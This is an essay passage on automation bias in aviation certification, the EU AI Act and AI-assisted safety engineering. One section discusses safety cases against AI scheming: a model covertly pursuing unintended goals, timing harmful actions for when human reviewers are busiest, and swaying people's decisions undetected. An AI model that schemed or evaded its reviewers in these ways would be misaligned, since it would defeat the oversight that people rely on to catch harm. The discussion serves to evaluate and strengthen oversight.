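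The role of human factors specialists is also uncertain, because the wording "as appropriate" lets a maker decide that a particular failure does not need them. The FAA's step-by-step overview still lists only engineering departments as examples of who should help classify failures, although another chapter stresses the importance of multi-disciplinary teams. A committee had earlier asked for systematic human factors analyses of every safety-critical function affected by a change to an existing aircraft. It also wanted makers to share their safety assumptions with airlines and test those assumptions against the airlines' experience. In its reply, the FAA (2022) agreed, as a first step, to evaluate its existing rules, policies and industry standards.

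### European and industry methods

EASA, the European regulator, has gone further in describing how to check assumptions about crews. It proposed a certification memorandum on human factors in functional hazard assessments. Such memoranda explain how EASA expects applicants to meet its rules. FlightGlobal reported that EASA had found a possible "disparity" between how manufacturers assumed crews would behave and how crews did behave. EASA also wrote that most applicants "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that their assumptions are valid.

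EASA's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* covers how crews recognise and diagnose a failure, two steps that existing guidance had neglected. It also sets criteria for how closely to examine each assumption. Manufacturers would have to follow a documented process and keep evidence that a regulator can trace. EASA published the memorandum as a proposal for public consultation, so it should not be treated as a settled requirement.

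EASA has finished a related memorandum, *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003*, on aircraft already in service. It sets out how makers should analyse reports of incidents in which people's actions led, or could lead, to an unsafe condition. In the proposed text, EASA said one aim was to find crew behaviour that differs from what the maker assumed during certification. This matters for automation bias because crews may check an aid carefully when it is new and stop after a few years. However, makers will mostly learn about lapses that cause an incident, because a crew that doesn't check an aid has nothing to report if the aid works that day.

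EUROCAE, a European body that develops aviation standards, is working on the same problem. Its systems engineering work includes a group on human factors in safety analysis, which is writing a report called "Human Considerations for Functional Hazard Assessments". EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2* page gives a target date of June 30, 2026, but still listed the report as a draft in late July.

American manufacturers have produced their own method. After the 737 MAX crashes, a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the safety recommendations that concerned human factors. The group made 15 recommendations of its own, on subjects including assumptions about crews, pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots for tests (GAMA, 2023). GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) then described a four-step method. The analyst identifies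 an error the crew could make, grades its severity assuming nothing prevents or limits it, lists the mitigations, and grades the severity again with those in place.

The method is qualitative and optional, and it resembles a functional hazard assessment that starts from a crew error instead of an equipment failure. For example, a crew might fail to notice that a descent aid has gone wrong. The result could be catastrophic without mitigations, but the analyst might reduce the grade to major if there is an independent low-altitude warning. If the mitigation is instead "the crew cross-check the altimeter", the analyst is relying on the same behaviour that has already failed, so there is little justification for the lower grade.

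### The case for joint ownership

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, has long argued that operator error is largely a product of the system people work in. If this is right, calling an error the cause of an accident stops the analysis too early. Engineers need to ask what made the action seem sensible at the time, and they cannot leave that question to another profession, because the answer often lies in their own design.

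The 737 MAX supports her argument. The crews had to sort out several alerts because Boeing had connected one sensor to several systems, and MCAS kept activating because of how Boeing had programmed it. A human factors specialist could have shown that pilots found this confusing, but requiring two sensors to agree before MCAS acted was an engineering task.

Leveson's method, STPA, treats an accident as a failure of control. In a 2017 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Engineering for Humans*, Megan France extended it to examine human decisions more closely. In her extension, the analyst asks how the operator chose what to do, what the operator believed about the system and its surroundings, and how those beliefs formed.

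The imaginary descent aid from earlier, which sometimes goes wrong silently while the altimeters stay correct, shows how this works for over-reliance. The loss to prevent is the death of people aboard, and the hazard is that the aircraft flies too close to the ground. The analyst draws a diagram in which the crew control the aid, the aid guides the aircraft, and the displays send information back to the crew, then looks for unsafe control actions, which include doing nothing when action is needed. One is that the crew do not take over when the aid guides the aircraft below the planned path, and France's questions help to explain why they do not.

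| Question | Possible answer | Possible change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did the crew choose what to do? | Nothing prompted a decision, so they left the aid on | Have them compare the aid with the altimeter at a set height |
| What did they believe? | The aid was on course and would warn them if it failed | Add an independent warning, so that they are right to expect one |
| How did they come to believe it? | The aid had worked on hundreds of flights, and its display looks the same when it is wrong | Show the two altitudes side by side, and let crews experience a failure in training |

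The last row includes a dependence that an ordinary fault tree leaves out, which is that the aid's good record leads the crew to stop checking. An engineer can do this analysis before the aid exists, whereas a test with airline crews needs at least a working simulation.

Human factors research also shows where this analysis could go wrong. An engineer might choose the change in the first row because it is cheap, add the check to the flight manual and consider the scenario closed. But in Skitka's experiment, an instruction to verify had no significant effect by itself, and an engineer would not learn from STPA that the procedure is weak. The method also doesn't provide a miss rate. An imaginative analyst can attribute almost any belief to the crew, so the analysis needs someone who knows which beliefs real pilots hold.

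### The case for specialists

Competence is therefore a strong reason to keep human factors specialists in charge of questions about crew behaviour. Boeing's safety assessment involved pilots but did not test them under the conditions they would face. Its simulator tests left out the alerts, although research had already linked competing alerts to narrowed attention and slower or badly prioritised responses. A specialist who knew that research would have had good reason to ask Boeing to include the alerts.

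Specialists also have reason to doubt that a safety assessment can ever settle how crews will behave. *Advanced automated glass cockpit certification: Being wary of human factors* points out that pilots develop expertise on an aircraft gradually, while certification gives an immediate and final verdict. For automation bias, this means that a maker tests crews before they have had time to become over-reliant. The paper also raises the question of how many errors in a test should lead a maker to revise a system, which the FAA's 2024 circular leaves to judgement.

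But the same case also counts against leaving the problem to specialists alone. The 1996 team had warned about confusing alerts, yet its warning did not change how Boeing tested its assumptions two decades later. Knowledge that stays in human factors reports, or in a separate demonstration of compliance with rule 25.1302, does not necessarily affect the severity grade, which determines how much protection engineers must build. EASA's proposal is promising because it would put the specialists' evidence into the hazard assessment, where the grade is set.

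Independence is another argument for separate assessments. Designing for a "major" failure usually costs less than designing for a "catastrophic" one, so a maker has a financial reason to believe that pilots will cope. If one team both grades the failure and judges how pilots will respond, there may be nobody outside the team to challenge the result. This is a good reason to have a separate reviewer, but that reviewer can check a joint assessment. Under section 108, the FAA's own human factors experts can question an analysis that the maker's engineers and specialists did together.

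Many specialists also worry that engineers will treat people as components with a failure rate. On the first Lion Air flight, the captain turned the trim off, turned it back on, and turned it off again when the problem returned. No checklist required this sensible experiment, and a failure rate would miss it because it would record only whether he carried out the expected procedure in time.

However, full credit also treats the pilot as a component, one that never fails. Boeing's assessment left crew error out of the calculation but still relied on pilots to respond immediately and correctly. Even a rough estimate that crews will miss some failures would have given engineers a reason to design an aircraft that depended less on the crew.

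## Automation bias in rules and safety arguments for AI

Aviation's rule 25.1302 covers over-reliance only by implication, but the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. This 2024 law regulates AI systems according to their risk, and it uses the term in Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as identifying people remotely from their faces, and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product.

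### What the AI Act requires, and from whom

The Act distinguishes the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the "deployer", which uses it. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

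The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must be able to keep in mind the risk of automation bias, in which people end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, particularly when it gives them information or recommendations for their decisions. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

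The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article places a duty on the overseer. If a doctor followed wrong advice from a high-risk system, a regulator applying these two articles would look at how the provider had designed the system and whom the hospital had assigned to oversee it.

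Awareness is a weak requirement, however. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the instructions makes overseers aware of automation bias, and the US military's safety standard ranks such warnings low. Awareness also does not reliably change behaviour. Skitka's teaching reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors. Article 14 opens with a stricter requirement, that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a provider whose overseers regularly miss errors might still be in breach. But the article gives no measure of effectiveness.

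Awareness is also hard to prove. Suppose a bank's staff review 1,000 credit ratings from an AI system and overturn 20 of them. They may have caught every mistake, or the system may have made 100 mistakes and they missed at least 80. Asking the staff whether they were watching for errors would not show which, since Mosier's pilots remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared. A regulator would need to know which ratings were wrong. That can take years to learn for a loan, and it may never be known for applicants the bank turned away.

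Although Article 14 does not require it, a provider or deployer could get better evidence by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the overseers catch.

It does go further for remote biometric identification, where a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Skitka's pairs of students caught no more of the aid's errors than students working alone. Checking separately should at least stop each person from leaving the work to the other, though both still start from the system's match. EU or national law can also drop the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and a wrong match in those areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

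### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

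Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Regulators presume that a system built to an official "harmonised" standard meets the corresponding requirement of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard to follow on automation bias.

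The 2026 regulation also weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. Now they only have to take measures to support that literacy. Lawmakers thought the original duty was too burdensome, especially for small companies.

Another change affects which systems count as high-risk. Under the regulation's preamble, an AI system has a "safety function" if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it is intended solely for user assistance or convenience. But people may not use a system as its provider intends. Airline crews came to depend on altitude alerts that designers had meant as backups, and users could likewise come to depend on an AI aid sold as a convenience.

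When EU authorities write certain aviation rules for AI safety components, they must take into account the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. The term "automation bias", which psychologists coined while studying pilots, could therefore enter European aviation rules.

### Causes in users, designs and organisations

Article 14 requires providers to address over-reliance but does not explain why it happens. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), places the causes at three levels, with a case study for each: the user's knowledge and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's policies and training.

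Their case study of users is about Tesla's Autopilot. Drivers often learn what the system can do by trying it, sometimes after a software update that comes with only written notes, and a little experience can make them overconfident. In December 2023, under pressure from US road safety regulators who had examined nearly 1,000 crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars. It updated their software, without offering drivers any training, to make alerts more prominent and to suspend drivers from using Autopilot if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

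Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards to make sure that users understand such systems, but their evidence suggests that the design is at least as much of a problem. The regulators found that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Even Jon McNeill, who was then Tesla's president and presumably knew the car well, wrote in 2016 that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

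The case study of design compares Airbus, whose aircraft have limits that pilots cannot exceed, with Boeing, whose pilots can override the limits. Kahn and colleagues think either philosophy can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. But the accidents they chose are poor examples of automation bias. The 737 MAX crews fought the automation. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft while an automatic stall warning sounded. Failing to act on a correct warning is close to the opposite of a commission error. The accident is better evidence for another of their concerns, that pilots lose the skill to take over when automation does most of the flying.

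The military comparison is more informative because the two systems use roughly the same technology. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them without human input. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics found that the Army's training favoured rote drills over judgement. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, which killed three people. In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. This is a commission error, and it shows that requiring human approval can add little safety.

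In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian ships, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew made this mistake even though the Navy preferred human decisions, several qualified sailors took part in identifying each contact, and a training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty.

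The two services had so few accidents, 15 years apart and in different kinds of fighting, that comparing them can't prove that policy caused either error. The comparison does suggest that an organisation that teaches people to distrust a system can reduce one kind of mistake but remain exposed to the other. Kahn and colleagues conclude that keeping a "human in the loop" cannot prevent all accidents.

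They also mention a case in which the people who relied too much on a system were not its operators. The UK Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 of its sub-postmasters because of a faulty accounting system. The sub-postmasters used the system every day, but the people pursuing them accepted its figures even though an error in the system was the more likely explanation, so training the operators would not have protected anyone.

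### Safety cases that count on human review

Some AI developers have adopted safety cases from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Part of the argument is that ordinary oversight already prevents nearly all employees from causing severe harm, so a scheming model would need exceptional stealth to get past it.

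Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, objected that human oversight fails in predictable ways, including automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure, manipulation by the model's output and reviewers' mistaken ideas of what an AI agent can do. They noted that in DeepMind's own tests, models could sway people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

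A safety argument that depends on human reviewers resembles the aircraft assessments that assumed pilots would always respond correctly. In both, the developer examines the machine closely but only assumes that the person will perform well. Suppose a company's AI agents write 10,000 code changes a month, and one in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw. If the company assumes its reviewers catch every flaw but they actually miss a fifth, two dangerous changes it hasn't accounted for will get through each month.

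The comparison is not exact, because DeepMind assumed only that oversight of AI would work at least as well as oversight of employees. This is more modest than assuming perfect reviewers, but it still needs evidence.

A pilot is better placed to catch an error than someone reviewing a model's output. The FAA wanted the crew to have a clear warning and enough time to respond before a manufacturer could count on them. A pilot who doubts an aid can also check an altimeter, while a reviewer may have only the model's output and the model's explanation of it. Timing is another difference, because a scheming model might act when reviewers are busiest, whereas an altimeter's failures aren't timed to exploit a busy crew. An analyst could not then estimate how often harmful actions go unnoticed by multiplying their rate by the reviewers' average miss rate, because the actions would come when the miss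 rate was highest.

In other ways the reviewer's job is easier than the pilot's. Pilots may have only minutes to act and cannot undo a crash, while a reviewer can often take longer, run tests and reverse a bad change. Developers can also measure reviewers' performance far more cheaply than aircraft makers can measure pilots'. If reviewers caught all of 300 planted flaws, the developer could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1% of similar flaws. It could collect this evidence during ordinary work, without a simulator. The result would not apply to flaws subtler than the planted ones, and reviewers who knew about the test might look harder than usual. Even so, the developer would have more evidence than the FAA had when it advised aircraft makers to assume that pilots would succeed.

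### Whether reviewers keep the ability to check

A reviewer who is willing to check may no longer have the skill to do so. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that has an automated checker and must decide how much practice to give the people who back it up. This problem differs from automation bias. The managers in the model foresee that skills will fade, but they allow it because human skill is less valuable while a good checker is working.

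In the model's main illustration, replacing a weak checker with a much better one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker is working. But the organisation then stops routine practice, so when the better checker first fails, the staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% in an organisation that had the weak checker. Even if the staff never improved during an outage, the organisation would still catch more errors overall with the better checker unless it was unavailable more than about 19% of the time. The organisation is therefore right to want the better checker, but would be wrong to claim in a safety case that its staff can take over when it fails.

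The managers could reduce the loss by telling staff to be more suspicious during an outage. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, detection at the start of the outage rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. Retraining helps later but does not protect the first decisions. If people lose 10% of their ability in each period and new training takes four periods to work, the organisation needs to start with about 37% more ability than the minimum (1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37).

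All these figures come from the model, and the measured evidence is more limited. In an observational study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. Lost skill could explain the drop, but so could a change in the patients or in how hard the doctors looked.

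Some regulators already require regular practice. A US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. The AI Act requires competent overseers but, as Gan and Gan point out, does not specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

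### Safety engineers who use AI

Safety engineers are now at risk of automation bias themselves, because they have begun to use language models to write fault trees and hazard analyses. They make an omission error when they overlook a hazard because the AI's draft left it out, and a commission error when they accept a wrong severity grade in the draft without checking it.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a theory of how a draft could narrow an engineer's thinking. The engineer works within the draft's categories, spends most of the time checking the hazards it lists instead of looking for others, and doubts any hazard that the AI did not mention. Siddique gives each effect a number and multiplies them:

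0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168

On these figures, the engineer keeps about 17% of the normal ability to find hazards that the AI missed. Siddique supposes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of all hazards and the AI finds 65%. An engineer who reviewed the AI's draft with full ability would find 85% of the remaining 35%, for a total of about 95%. With only 17% of that ability, the total is 70%, well below the 85% the engineer would find alone.

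Managers can make this worse. Some vendors claim that AI cuts certification effort by 60% to 80%, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the analysis. Siddique assumes a cut of 40%, which lowers the total to 68%.

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering. Siddique reports 90% when the engineer does the analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps, but that figure leaves out the time cut included in the 68%. Applying Siddique's formulas with and without the cut gives a fairer comparison between the ways of working.

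| Way of working | Hazards found with full time | Hazards found with 40% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer alone | 85% | 51% |
| AI writes the draft, engineer reviews it | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer goes first, AI looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |

Having the engineer go first is much better when the engineer has the full time. With 40% less time, the order hardly matters, and either order is better than a hurried engineer working alone. A company that adopts the better order but also shortens the schedule could lose the whole benefit of the change.

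The theory is most useful for showing what researchers need to measure. Using Siddique's figures, and assuming the engineer has full time, the AI's draft helps if the engineer keeps more than about 67% of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. Skitka's experiment gives a rough idea of a real value: students with an automated aid noticed events it failed to announce about 61% as often as students without one. If that held for safety engineers, the engineer and the AI together would find about 83% of hazards, slightly fewer than the engineer alone. But the students were watching a screen for events they had been told about beforehand. An engineer has to imagine hazards that nobody has listed, and a draft might interfere with that much more.

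Researchers have so far mostly measured the quality of the AI's drafts. Siddique cites one test in which 64% of a language model's responses contained useful information for a hazard analysis. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA analysis. In a third, four models wrote scenarios for a hazard study in the style used by the chemical industry, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. These studies appeared between 2023 and 2025, and current models may do considerably better. Better drafts would miss fewer hazards, but engineers would also have less reason to check them.

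None of these figures measures whether engineers find fewer hazards after reading an AI draft. The closest measured effect comes from a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Researchers could test Siddique's theory directly by giving safety engineers a system whose accidents are already known. Half of the engineers would start from an AI draft that omits some of the causes, and the researchers would compare how many of those causes each group finds.

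Some engineering work doesn't need to depend on a reviewer's alertness. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes deciding separately for each piece of work whether AI should take part and what evidence its output needs before anyone uses it. In Tan's case study, an AI wrote a program that generates the geometry of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The program passed all 23 required automatic checks at the first attempt. Some later stress results looked favourable, but there wasn't enough evidence that the calculation was accurate enough, so under the rules those results went to an engineer instead of passing.

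Tan ran this single case and does not claim that it shows the workflow is safe. The case does show how a team can set the conditions for accepting an AI's work before anyone sees a persuasive result. Tan also cautions that a record of human acceptance does not prove the accepted work is correct.

Automatic checks help much less with hazard analysis, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check the draft against. Siddique points out that a finished hazard table that engineers thought through carefully can look identical to one they produced by lightly editing an AI's draft. An independent assessor therefore has to ask how the engineers worked, and a dated list of the hazards they found before opening the AI's draft would be good evidence.
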